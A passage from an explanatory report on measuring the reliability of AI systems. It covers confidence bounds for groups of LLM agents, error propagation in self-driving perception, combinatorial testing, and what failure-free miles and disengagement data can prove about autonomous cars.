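| Exactly one fails | 6% | 0% |
| Exactly two fail | 0% | 6% |
| All three fail | 8% | 6% |

The same table gives limits for other arrangements. If one success is enough, the system fails 6% to 8% of the time, compared with 0.1% under independence. A majority vote fails 8% to 12% of the time, compared with 2.8%. A single agent's failure rate of 10% falls within that range, so the records for pairs can't show whether voting helps.

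Sampling error can lower the floor considerably. In this example, the floor is twice a pair's success rate minus a single agent's success rate. If every rate could be off by two percentage points, the floor would drop from 86% to 2 × 0.86 − 0.92 = 80%.

Bhardwaj and colleagues applied the method to four copies of mistral-small that worked separately on the same 717 missions. All four succeeded on 53.3% of them.

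| Rates used | Floor if the measured rates were exact | Floor with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single agents and pairs | 50.8% | 24.55% |
| Single agents, pairs and groups of three | 52.7% | 41.16% |

Adding the four rates for groups of three raised the guaranteed success rate from 0.2455 to 0.4116 without any new missions. Adding rates doesn't always raise the guarantee, because each one takes a share of the allowed 5% error and widens the other intervals. The researchers also give a version that fixes the shares in advance, so that adding rates can never lower the guarantee. When only single agents and pairs are used, this version's guarantee is about one percentage point lower.

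The certificate wasn't needed for these data, because all four agents had worked on the same missions and their joint successes could be counted directly. An ordinary 95% lower bound on the rate at which all four succeed is about 50%. The researchers recommend this direct bound wherever it is available. The certificate is useful when nobody has run the whole group together, for example because different teams tested the agents three at a time on missions of the same kind.

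The floor also assumes that the missions are independent of each other, though not that the agents are. The researchers checked whether failures clustered in the order the missions ran and found little sign of it. Treating the 717 missions as 478 independent ones would lower the floor by 2.7 points. The floor was measured on six kinds of mission and isn't guaranteed to hold for others. Bhardwaj and colleagues limit it to the models, missions and arrangement they tested.

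Structural engineers have used the same search for decades. Song and Der Kiureghian (2003), in *Bounds on System Reliability by Linear Programming*, showed that the search gives the narrowest possible limits for any arrangement of components and any set of known rates. Bhardwaj and colleagues claim to be the first to combine it with exact intervals to certify groups of agents from a finite number of tests.

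A chain of fifty agents has more than a million billion patterns of success and failure to search. Byun and Song (2020), in *Bounds on Reliability of Larger Systems by Linear Programming*, reduced the memory this search requires by solving a series of smaller problems. The main obstacle is then the number of known rates rather than the number of components. Bhardwaj and colleagues leave large groups of agents to future work.

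### Why more data can make a fitted model worse

An engineer might prefer to fit a dependence model, such as a Gaussian copula, to predict how often all the agents succeed. The bootstrap is a common way to add a margin for sampling error. The engineer draws missions at random from the test results, with repeats allowed, until the new sample is as large as the original, and then refits the model. After several hundred repetitions, the engineer reports a value near the bottom of the predictions as the lower bound.

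The margin accounts for sampling error but not for a wrong model. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example with three agents that each succeed 60% of the time, where each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. A Gaussian copula with these rates predicts that all three succeed together 39.2% of the time. The same rates also allow a figure as low as 33.0%, so no amount of data on single agents and pairs can distinguish the two cases.

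If the worst case is the true one, the copula's prediction is 6.2 points too high. Running four times as many missions cuts the bootstrap margin by about half but doesn't reduce this error. Once the margin is smaller than 6.2 points, the reported lower bound is usually above the true value.

The researchers simulated both cases 200 times at each of four sample sizes and counted how often the bound was at or below the true success rate, as it should be about 190 times:

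| Missions | Bound valid when the copula is right | Bound valid when the copula is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 190 of 200 | 72 of 200 |
| 500 | 192 of 200 | 14 of 200 |
| 1,000 | 192 of 200 | 6 of 200 |
| 2,000 | 188 of 200 | 2 of 200 |

The linear-programming floor was valid in all 1,600 simulations. That is more often than the 95% it promises, so it is cautious.

This test proves that a fitted model can fail badly without warning, but the researchers deliberately chose the least favourable case. Real agents' failures may follow the copula more closely, although Chen's 67 models are one real example of a poor fit. An engineer can still use a fitted model for a best estimate, as long as nobody treats its lower bound as a guarantee.

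In an earlier version of the paper, the simulated data came from the copula itself, so the model was correct and the failure could not have occurred. An early script also counted program crashes as invalid bounds. The researchers disclose both mistakes. The argument about the shrinking margin doesn't depend on the simulation, and readers can check it themselves.

### Stopping when the figure looks good

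Operators rarely decide in advance how many missions to run. A team that watches the success rate and stops when it looks high enough will sometimes stop on a lucky streak, and ordinary confidence bounds don't account for this.

Bhardwaj and colleagues adapt a method based on betting. Suppose a team wants evidence that its system succeeds in more than 80% of missions. The team starts with an imaginary stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.125 after each success and halves it after each failure. If the true success rate is exactly 80%, the stake stays the same on average, because 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1. A theorem published by Jean Ville in 1939 implies that the stake then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The team can therefore check after every mission and issue a certificate as soon as the stake reaches 20, which takes at least 26 missions. Of 8,000 simulated sequences with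 a true rate of 80%, 4.7% led to a false certificate.

This method allows missions to depend on each other, as long as the claim being tested implies that the chance of success on the next mission, given everything so far, never exceeds 80%. It requires runs of the complete system, so it can't replace the linear-programming floor when those runs are missing. Reaching 20 is evidence that the chance of success was above 80% at some point during the test, but it doesn't show that the system is still reliable. In one check of the software, a certificate remained valid through 340 consecutive failures, as the theory allows.

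## Self-driving perception, where one stage's errors cause the next stage's

Bhardwaj and colleagues did not distinguish between mistakes that an agent inherits from the agent before it and mistakes that the two share. Engineers working on a similar problem in self-driving cars use the timing of errors to estimate how many a component makes by itself and how many it inherits.

In *Quantifying Error Propagation in Multi-Stage Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Fenglian Pan, Zhang and colleagues applied this method to a camera and the software that finds objects in its images. (The Pan named earlier is Rong Pan.) In *Reliability modeling for perception systems in autonomous vehicles* (2024), the team extended the method to components that work in parallel, and in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*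 (2026), they made it faster.

### From sensors to positions on the road

The perception system in the later papers has three stages. In the first, a camera records images, and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, records a three-dimensional point cloud. In the second, one module searches the images for vehicles and pedestrians while another searches the point cloud. The last stage, localisation, combines the two sets of detections and calculates where each object is on the road.

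The three stages form a chain, but the two detectors provide some redundancy, since one may find a car that the other has missed.

An error is primary if the module itself causes it, as when a detector misses a car in a clear image, and propagated if it results from bad input. Rain on the lens, for example, may blur an image, so that the detector misses a car and the localisation module then fails to place that car on the road.

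The car's log records which module made an error and when, but not why. Even the logs of both stages are not enough to determine whether an upstream error caused a downstream one. An upstream error makes a downstream error more likely but not certain, so a detector that missed a car in a blurred image might have missed it in a clear one too.

### A failure intensity that rises and fades

The model describes each module by its failure intensity, the expected number of failures per unit of exposure at a given moment, given what has happened so far. Exposure here is driving time. At time t, a downstream module has the intensity

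λ(t) = μ + Σ M · ω · exp(−ω(t − tⱼ))

The baseline μ is the rate of primary errors, which the model assumes is constant. The sum covers every upstream error before t, at times t₁, t₂ and so on. M is the average number of extra downstream errors that one upstream error causes, and ω sets how quickly that error's effect fades. If several upstream modules feed the same module, each has its own M and ω, and the model adds their effects. Statisticians call a process in which events raise the rate of later events a Hawkes process.

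The effect fades because a car acts mainly on its latest data. A new image arrives a fraction of a second after a bad one and usually corrects the error.

In a numerical test, Fenglian Pan and colleagues used μ = 3, M = 1 and ω = 2. Suppose the unit of time is a second and the camera produces a single bad image:

| Time after the bad image | Errors per second | Chance that an error at this moment is propagated |
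|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 5.00 | 40% |
| 0.5 seconds | 3.74 | 20% |
| 1 second | 3.27 | 8% |
| 2 seconds | 3.04 | 1% |

The intensity jumps from 3 to 5, because M · ω = 2, and then falls back towards 3. The last column is the triggered share of the intensity, which is 2/5 immediately after the bad image. In the first second, the detector makes 3.86 errors on average instead of 3. The bad image causes one extra error in total, and the remaining 0.14 comes later.

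### Sorting errors without labels

Engineers can estimate μ, M and ω with the expectation-maximisation algorithm, even though they don't know which downstream errors were propagated. The algorithm starts with a guess at the three values and uses them to calculate the chance that each downstream error was propagated, as in the table. It then uses those chances to re-estimate the three values, and repeats both steps.

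In the expectation step, the algorithm divides each downstream error among its possible causes in proportion to how much each contributes to the intensity. An error half a second after the bad image counts as 0.8 of a primary error and 0.2 of a propagated one. In the maximisation step, the algorithm uses these shares to update the parameters. The new μ is the total of the primary shares divided by the observation time. The new M is roughly the total of the propagated shares divided by the number of upstream errors, and the new ω is roughly one divided by the average delay between cause and effect. The algorithm repeats both steps until the values stop changing noticeably.

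The algorithm becomes slow on long records because it compares every downstream error with every earlier upstream error. A record ten times as long has about a hundred times as many pairs. The 2026 paper therefore cuts the record into windows and considers only pairs within the same window. With 100 equal windows, this reduces the number of pairs to about a hundredth. The paper then multiplies the windows' likelihoods (the probability of the observed errors, given the parameters) as if the windows were independent. Statisticians call this product a composite likelihood.

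If the windows are too short, the algorithm misses causes that lie in the previous window and counts their effects as primary errors. Fenglian Pan and colleagues measured this on simulated records 5,000 time units long, with two upstream modules and one downstream module. These are the average estimates from 100 repetitions, with M given for one of the upstream modules:

| Method | Baseline μ | Extra errors per upstream error, M |
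|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| Whole record at once | 0.481 | 0.295 |
| 100 windows of 50 units | 0.494 | 0.281 |
| 500 windows of 10 units | 0.533 | 0.251 |

For records of four different lengths, the shortest window that did about as well as analysing the whole record was 50 units, which is 15 times the average delay of 3.3 units in these data. Even analysing the whole record underestimated the baseline by about 4%, too consistently to be due to chance. The error is small, but the paper doesn't account for it.

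Separating a module's own errors from propagated ones shows engineers where to make improvements. In these simulations, each of the two upstream modules makes 0.2 errors per unit of time, so the downstream module makes 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. About a fifth of the downstream module's errors are propagated, and perfect upstream modules would remove only that fifth.

### Injecting errors in a simulator

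The model requires data on how errors pass from one module to the next, which existing road data don't include. Public records of test drivers taking back control describe whole cars, and collections of sensor recordings describe separate modules.

The team used a simulated car whose modules exchange messages through the Robot Operating System, a common software framework for robots. Their error injector intercepts a message between two modules, corrupts it and passes it on. It can add random noise to an image or remove some of the points in a lidar point cloud. The engineer chooses the module, the time and the probability of an injection.

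The engineer therefore knows what caused the upstream error. Because the injector acts at random times, nothing else in the scene can have caused both that error and a later one. On a real road, a crowded junction might make the detectors and the localisation module fail within the same second. The model could misclassify this common-cause failure as error propagation, since it uses only the timing of the errors.

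Even with injection, researchers can't tell which downstream errors the injected errors caused, because any of those downstream errors might have happened anyway. In the 2022 experiment, the researchers first ran the simulator without injections to measure the baseline. Any increase above that baseline in later runs came from the injected errors.

For the 2026 experiment, the team injected errors into both detectors at rates based on published tests of detectors in bad weather:

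| Weather imitated | Camera detector | Lidar detector |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0% | 0% |
| Snow | 40% | 25% |
| Rain | 55% | 50% |
| Fog | 60% | 60% |

Each run lasted 200 seconds, and the simulator recorded errors 20 times a second. The bad weather lasted throughout some runs, while in others it was present only from 50 to 100 seconds and from 150 to 200 seconds. The team repeated each scenario 30 times.

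*Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) classifies error injection as accelerated testing. Engineers testing an electronic part may heat it so that it fails sooner, then use a physical law to estimate its life at normal temperatures. With injected errors, an engineer who has estimated M in a simulator must instead find out how often upstream errors happen on the road, because the rate of propagated errors is M times the rate of upstream errors.

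### What the predictions show

In 2022, Fenglian Pan and colleagues compared their model with a Poisson process, in which the failure intensity is constant and past errors have no effect. They fitted both models to the first nine units of simulated driving and predicted how many objects the detector would miss in the tenth. Over 30 repetitions, their model's average prediction error was 15.3% lower than the Poisson process's when the injected fault distorted the images, 53.5% lower when it made them noisy, and 34.2% lower when it damaged them.

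The 2026 paper compares its new model's predictions of localisation errors with those of other models, including a Poisson process and models whose intensity changes smoothly over time, such as the Gompertz model. The team fitted every model to the first 180 seconds and predicted the last 20. All the models did about equally well when the bad weather lasted throughout, but the new model did much better when the bad weather came and went. The paper plots the prediction errors but doesn't give the numbers.

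The equal results in steady weather make sense because, if upstream errors arrive at a steady rate, propagated errors do too, and one constant intensity can account for both. In the simulated records above, a single rate of 0.62 would predict the total as well as a model that splits the rate into 0.5 and 0.12. Ignoring error propagation makes predictions worse only when the rate of upstream errors changes.

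The intermittent runs put the simpler models at a disadvantage because injections were active for 80 of the first 180 seconds but for all of the last 20. A constant rate fitted to the first 180 seconds was bound to be too low for the rest. The 2022 numerical test had the same problem. Upstream errors began halfway through and then occurred 20 times per unit, so the downstream rate climbed to about 23 per unit. A constant rate fitted to the first nine units would predict about 11 errors for the tenth.

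A model with one error rate for good weather and another for bad would probably have closed much of this gap, but neither paper includes one in its comparison. It is also unclear from the 2026 paper whether the new model received the upstream errors from the last 20 seconds. If it did, it had data that the other models lacked, and an operator could not make the same prediction in advance. The results are good evidence that upstream errors raise the rate of downstream errors in the simulator, but weaker evidence that the new model is the best way to forecast downstream errors.

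These results do not give a failure probability for a car on the road. Random noise in an image is only a rough substitute for fog, and a localisation error lasting a twentieth of a second may have no effect on the driving. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* argues that engineers still need physical tests to validate or calibrate virtual ones. The 2026 paper leaves real-world data to future work.

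The model also assumes that the two detectors fail independently once the weather is known. If each fails 60% of the time in fog, both would fail 36% of the time. But fog varies in thickness, and a dense patch could make both fail at once. Given only the individual failure rates, the joint rate could be anywhere from 20% to 60% (the Fréchet bounds).

Joint failures probably matter most for localisation, which can use either detector's results. The model adds the detectors' effects, so it can't represent a localisation module that still works when one detector fails but not when both do.

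### Failures that need several conditions at once

Many failures happen only when particular conditions coincide. A car might recognise an overturned lorry in clear weather and an ordinary lorry in fog, but miss an overturned lorry in fog. Testing each condition separately would not reveal this failure.

Engineers cannot test every combination of conditions, so they need to know how many a typical failure requires. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began studying this in 1999. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, give the example of a microwave oven that fails only when two conditions are met: the power is on "High" and the timer is set to 20 minutes.

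One study analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Testing every pair of settings would have caught 97% of the failures behind 109 medical device recalls that had enough detail to analyse, and the most complicated failure needed four conditions. In the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six.

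Testing pairs was not always enough. In the planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, it found over 80% of the faults that produced incorrect plans or no plan, but only about half of the faults in the software's engine and interfaces.

NIST calls the general pattern the interaction rule. Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* states that all or nearly all failures involve one to six factors, and its *Our Research Program* says the rule holds across thousands of failure reports.

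These counts may leave out the most complicated failures. Another 233 medical recalls didn't include enough information to count the conditions, and failures with many causes may be harder to describe. Such failures are also rarer. If each condition has two equally likely values, a failure that needs six particular values occurs once in 64 uses, while one that needs sixteen occurs once in 65,536 and may never be reported.

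### Testing every pair in eight runs

Suppose a driving scene has 20 conditions with two values each, such as fog or no fog and day or night. There are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs of conditions, and each pair has four possible settings. The totals grow quickly for larger groups:

| Conditions taken together | Groups | Settings per group | Combinations to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 190 | 4 | 760 |
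| Three | 1,140 | 8 | 9,120 |
| Four | 4,845 | 16 | 77,520 |
| All twenty | 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

Engineers need far fewer tests than combinations, because every test sets all 20 conditions and so covers 190 pairs. A covering array is a set of tests that includes every combination of a chosen size.

Eight tests are enough to cover all 760 settings of pairs. In the first test, every condition is off. Each condition is on in four of the other seven tests, with a different set of four for each condition. There are 35 such sets, enough for the 20 conditions. Any two sets of four tests out of seven overlap, so every pair of conditions is on together in at least one test. Because the sets differ, each condition in a pair is also on in at least one test where the other is off. Both are off in the first test.

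Covering triples takes at least eight tests. Kuhn and colleagues suggest multiplying such a minimum by two or three to get a practical number, which gives roughly 16 to 24 tests. Conditions with more values require many more tests. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that covering every group of four among 20 inputs with ten values each may take 20,000 tests.

The method works best when a combination either always causes a failure or never does. A neural network may recognise an overturned lorry in one foggy image and miss it in the next, depending on details that "fog" and "overturned lorry" don't capture. If it misses the lorry in 5% of such images, an engineer would need 59 independent tests of that combination for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

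Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may also work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events. Perception software is an example, since a blurred image can affect what happens a second later.

The failure reports behind the interaction rule describe conventional software, so they don't show how many conditions must combine to make a neural network fail. In conventional code, a programmer may write a rule that applies only when two variables have particular values. A neural network calculates its answer from thousands of pixels, and conditions such as fog are labels that people apply to the scene. Six labelled conditions may therefore not be enough to describe its failures. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* reports that Cody and colleagues (2022) used combinatorial methods in machine learning for another purpose, dividing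 data into training and test sets, which helps to check how well a model handles new inputs.

A covering array also can't give a failure probability by itself, because it includes combinations regardless of how common they are. To weight the results by the operational profile, an engineer must know how often the conditions coincide. Suppose a car spends 2% of its driving time in poor visibility and 0.1% near fallen branches. Multiplying these gives 1 in 50,000 for both together, but storms cause both, so the true share could be as high as 1 in 1,000.

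## Self-driving cars on the road, and what failure-free miles prove

Driving on public roads tests the whole car in the conditions it will meet in service, so nobody has to estimate how often storms and fallen branches coincide. But fatal crashes are rare even among human drivers, so a self-driving car can cover a great many miles without one and still be more dangerous than a human driver.

### 275 million miles without a death

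In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that their rate was no higher.

They treated each mile as a separate trial with the same small probability p of a death. The chance of n miles without one is then

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

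For 95% confidence, a car as dangerous as a human driver must have only a 5% chance of completing the test. Setting e^(−pn) to 0.05 gives n = ln(20)/p, or about 3/p. With p = 1.09 in 100 million, n is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

The 95% means that cars less safe than human drivers would rarely produce such a record. It is not the probability that the cars are as safe as people. Even cars safer than human drivers would often fail the test. A car with half the human death rate would pass only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the rate would pass 74% of the time.

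The mileage needed to show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers grows quickly once deaths occur. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, quote a RAND figure of 4.97 billion miles for cars with a death rate 20% below the human one. Such cars would cause about 43 deaths over that distance. Allowing for chance, the true average could be as high as 54, which is the number expected at the human rate.

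Two papers from 1993 had made the general case against proving very low failure rates by testing. Butler and Finelli considered life-critical software, such as flight controls. If the limit is one failure in a billion hours, the formula above requires three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one computer. They added that using redundant programs doesn't avoid the problem, because checking whether the programs fail independently at such low rates would take just as long.

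Littlewood and Strigini considered an assessor with no prior knowledge, to whom every failure rate seems equally plausible at the start. After t hours without a failure, this assessor can put the chance of surviving another t hours at only one half. By that reasoning, 275 million miles without a failure give even odds that the next 275 million will be failure-free, and any stronger claim needs evidence from outside the test.

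### What a fleet's mileage supports

Waymo, the self-driving car company that began as a Google project, had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads by 2020. Even if no one had died in those miles, the 95% upper bound on the death rate would have been 15 per 100 million miles, about fourteen times the human rate. Companies usually had to keep a safety driver in the car during testing, so a failure-free record from that period measures the combined performance of the car and the safety driver.

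Driverless fleets don't have the second problem, and their less serious crashes are common enough to count. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles and a driverless fleet has 25 in 50 million miles. The 95% upper bound for the fleet is about 35 crashes, well below the 50 expected of human drivers over the same distance, so the fleet clearly has a lower rate of injury crashes.

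The same 50 million miles provide almost no evidence about deaths. Human drivers would cause an average of about half a death over that distance, and none 58% of the time. Inferring that a fleet with fewer injuries probably has fewer deaths requires assuming that the two stay in roughly the same proportion. That assumption may not hold, because a fault that makes a car fail to detect a pedestrian at high speed might cause few crashes but a large share of deaths.

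Comparing injuries also requires that the human drivers used similar roads at similar times and that both sides reported the same kinds of crash.

### The least favourable prior

Assessors usually know something about a car before it goes on the road. A Bayesian prior can express this knowledge, but few people could justify a full probability distribution over death rates below one in 100 million.

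Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only what the evidence justifies, for example "I am 90% sure that the rate is at most one death in a billion miles". Infinitely many priors fit this statement, and the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after the test.

Zhao and colleagues proved that this worst prior puts all its probability on just two death rates. Let θ be the prior confidence that the car meets its engineering goal, a rate of at most ε, and let p be the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. After n clean miles, the assessor's confidence that the true rate is at most p can be no lower than

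θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose that θ is 90%, the goal is one death per billion miles, the claim is at most one death per 100 million miles, and the cars have driven 100 million miles without a death.

The worst prior places the whole 90% at exactly one in a billion, the highest rate that meets the goal and therefore the least likely to produce a clean record. A car with this rate would complete the test without a failure 90.5% of the time.

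The remaining 10% of the probability lies just above one in 100 million. Of the rates that break the claim, this is the lowest and so the most likely to produce a failure-free record by luck. A car with this rate would complete the test without a failure 36.8% of the time. No probability lies between the two points, because a rate there would satisfy the claim.

Multiplying gives 0.9 × 0.905 = 0.814 for the good car and 0.1 × 0.368 = 0.037 for the bad one. The confidence is therefore 0.814 / (0.814 + 0.037), or about 96%.

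### How much of the 96% was there already

Most of that confidence came from the prior. The assessor started with odds of 9 to 1 that the car was good and ended with odds of 22 to 1. The 100 million miles multiplied the odds by less than 2.5, and they would have done the same for any other starting confidence:

| Prior confidence in the goal | Confidence in the claim after 100 million clean miles | Clean miles needed for 95% |
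|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 571 million |
| 50% | 71% | 327 million |
| 90% | 96% | 83 million |

RAND's formula would require 300 million miles for this claim. For the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, Zhao and colleagues calculate that 69 million miles are needed if the prior confidence that the car meets a goal a hundred times lower is 90%, and 476 million if it is 10%. RAND's figure for the human rate, 275 million, lies between the two.

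The mileage needed depends on the goal as well as the assessor's confidence in it. If the assessor in the example were 90% sure only that the rate was at most five in a billion, reaching 95% confidence in the claim would take 149 million failure-free miles instead of 83 million. If the goal were the same as the claim, one in 100 million, the worst prior would put both points at practically the same rate, and confidence would stay at 90% however far the cars drove without failure. For the same reason, failure-free miles can never support a claim stricter than the goal.

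The reduction from 275 million miles to 69 million is justified only if evidence supports the 90% belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that belief on a separate safety system that can stop the car when the main software fails and is simple enough for engineers to verify by ordinary methods. The figure could then start from the share of similar systems that proved as good as their verification suggested. Nuclear engineers may have such a track record. For self-driving cars the record is still short, and a 90% belief that a new car is a hundred times safer than a human driver would be hard to defend.

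With the same 90% prior, a single death raises the mileage needed to support the human rate from 69 million to about 1.56 billion. The worst prior is now one in which a car that meets the goal is almost perfect, because a death would be so unlikely for such a car that it counts heavily against the goal having been met. How close to perfect depends on the floor that the assessor sets for the death rate. Zhao and colleagues chose one death per million billion miles, to allow for accidents such as a burst tyre. Raising the floor to one death per million million miles would lower the requirement to about 920 million miles, so the choice of floor needs its own justification.

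The method can look harsh after many deaths. With 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles to support a rate of 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, while a prior that treats all rates as equally likely requires 6.4 billion. Zhao and colleagues compare both with RAND's 4.97 billion, but that figure is the mileage needed to support only the human rate of 1.09, which is easier to show.

### Cautious about the wrong question

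A prior that is cautious for one claim can be far too optimistic for another. An insurer, for example, might care about the average death rate rather than the chance that the rate is below a limit. The worst prior for the average also has two points, but it gives the bad car a higher death rate.

In the example with the 90% prior, suppose the cars have driven only 20 million clean miles. The right prior for the claim of one death in 100 million miles gives 91.5% confidence. The prior that is worst for the average sets the bad car's rate at about five deaths in 100 million miles. A car that bad is less likely to have a clean record, so this prior gives 96% confidence, and the claim would wrongly pass a 95% threshold.

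Zhao and colleagues show that mistakes of this kind always make the assessment too optimistic. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) reaches the same conclusion about the chance that software will handle its next m demands without failing. The worst prior depends on the assessor's claim, the test results and the statistical model that links the claim to the results.

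### When clean miles count against a car

All these calculations treat each mile as independent. But a car that has just made a mistake in heavy rain may well make another in the next mile. A long clean record may also have causes other than safe driving, such as easy roads or a fault in the system that records failures.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets the assessor express doubt that failures are independent. Its model has two unknowns, the overall chance of failure on a mile and the chance of failure on a mile that follows a failure. Failures cluster if the second is higher than the first, and the assessor states a probability φ that it is.

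In the worst case, the clusters never end. The car's failure rate is just above the claimed limit, but the failures all come in one unbroken run. Either the car fails on every mile or it fails on none, and the chance of a clean record is almost 1 however long the test lasts. The confidence formula becomes approximately

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ − φ)e^(−pn) + φ]

The last φ does not shrink as the miles accumulate, while everything else does. Here is the earlier example again, with a 90% prior confidence in the goal and a 1% doubt about independence:

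| Clean miles | Confidence if miles are independent | Confidence with a 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| 450 million | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| 1 billion | over 99.9% | 97.1% |
| 2 billion | over 99.9% | 92.4% |
| 4.5 billion | over 99.9% | 50.0% |

Confidence rises at first and then falls as failure-free miles accumulate. A car that meets its goal of one death in a billion miles should cause about four or five deaths in 4.5 billion miles, and it would have a clean record only 1% of the time. Because such a record is so unlikely even for a car that meets its goal, the assessor has to consider that something is wrong with the test.

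At 100 million miles the doubt lowers confidence by less than one percentage point, and no fleet discussed here has driven far enough for the decline to matter. In other cases a small doubt has a large effect. Salako and Zhao give an example of software that has handled 100,000 demands without a failure. An assessor who assumes independence can be 99% confident that the software fails on at most 0.0047% of demands. If the assessor has a 0.35% doubt about that assumption, the bound rises to about 10%.

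Some additional evidence can prevent the decline in confidence. If the software might be free of faults, as a simple shutdown system for a nuclear reactor might be, a perfect record is no longer suspicious and confidence keeps rising, but nobody can say that a self-driving car's software might be fault-free. An isolated failure also helps eventually, because it rules out the possibility that the car fails on every mile or on none, although the assessor then needs far more failure-free miles to make up for it.

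The assessor could also assume a limit on how long runs of failures last. Under the same model, if runs average no more than ten miles, the 1% doubt in the example never lowers confidence below its starting level, and confidence approaches 98.9%. This limit seems easy to defend for a single car, which is unlikely to keep driving after a fatal crash, but less so for a fleet, because its miles come from many cars and one cause can affect them all.

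### One power cut and a whole fleet

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across a large part of the city, and many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the streets. The cars ran the same software and met the same unusual condition on the same day. This was a common-cause failure among separate cars rather than redundant components.

Such an event is hard to predict from ordinary mileage. A thousand cars that cover 100,000 miles on a normal day have not tested how the software responds to a city-wide power cut. The relevant exposure is the number of power cuts, which is small and does not grow when the operator adds cars, although a larger fleet means that more cars stop when the power fails.

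A count of stopped cars gives a far less certain estimate of the long-run rate of stops if a single event caused them all than if the stops were independent. Suppose 100 cars in a fleet stop during 10 million miles of driving. The best estimate is 100 stops per 10 million miles in either case. If the stops were independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 118 stops per 10 million miles. If one event caused them all, the analyst has seen only one event, and the upper bound is 4.74 events per 10 million miles. At 100 cars per event, that is 474 stops.

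The average rate also doesn't show how many cars stopped at once, which is what made the failure serious. If a hundred cars stop in one evening, they can block roads that the emergency services need, whereas the same number of stops spread over a hundred days would only inconvenience passengers and some other drivers. An operator therefore needs a limit on simultaneous failures as well as on failures per mile.

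### Logs that record only "failure"

A fleet's records may also lack details that an assessor needs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) examines this problem for one component, the monitor that decides whether to intervene or let the car continue. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, and some logs record that it failed without recording how.

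Leaving out the type of failure makes no difference when there have been no failures. After one failure, the omission may matter a great deal and, perhaps unexpectedly, can make the assessor too confident.

If the log records the type of each failure, a pessimist can suppose that a good monitor would almost never fail in that way, which would make the failure strong evidence that the monitor is bad. The pessimist has a weaker case if the log records only the total, because the total doesn't separate the two kinds of error.

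The size of the effect depends on what else the assessor knows. Salako and Muhammad assume 90% prior confidence that the monitor fails at most about once in 9 billion decisions. They then ask how many more clean decisions would restore the confidence lost through one failure. If the assessor can set a floor only for the total failure rate, and knows the failure's type, no number is enough. The calculation looks different if the assessor can say that each kind of error happens at least once in a million billion decisions:

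| Clean decisions before the failure | Extra clean decisions needed, type unknown | Extra clean decisions needed, type known |
|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 1.4 billion | 1.5 billion |
| 900 billion | 9 billion | more than 10 trillion |

The gap of three orders of magnitude that the paper emphasises therefore appears only after an enormous number of clean decisions. A monitor that decides several times a second will reach that number much sooner than a record counted in miles. For shorter records, not knowing the split between false alarms and missed dangers hardly matters if both floors are justified. An assessor who has only the total can be conservative by calculating the confidence for every possible split and reporting the lowest.

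Even a detailed log may not show whether the monitor failed. If the monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, including how other drivers would have reacted. The calculations above assume that these simulations are correct.

### Disengagements in California

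Serious crashes are rare, so many analysts instead study disengagements, when a car leaves autonomous mode and a human takes over. Companies testing on California's roads must report them. Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 disengagements that four companies reported between December 2017 and November 2019.

Raw counts would have put Waymo last, with 224. But it also drove by far the most, about 2.7 million miles, while Zoox drove about 100,000. The researchers therefore modelled each company's expected number of disengagements in a month as the miles driven that month multiplied by a rate that grows or shrinks by a constant percentage:

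| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in the rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% (−5.1 to +1.0%) |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% (−9.1 to −4.7%) |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% (−20.4 to −6.2%) |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% (−3.6 to +5.5%) |

These intervals allow for counts that vary more than chance alone would explain. If disengagements were independent events, the variance of a monthly count would equal its average. Waymo's counts had about twice that variance, so the researchers multiplied the standard error of its trend by the square root of 2.03, or about 1.4. Before this correction, the upper end of Waymo's interval lay almost exactly at zero, which looked like weak evidence of improvement. After it, the interval clearly included zero, so the data were consistent with no change.

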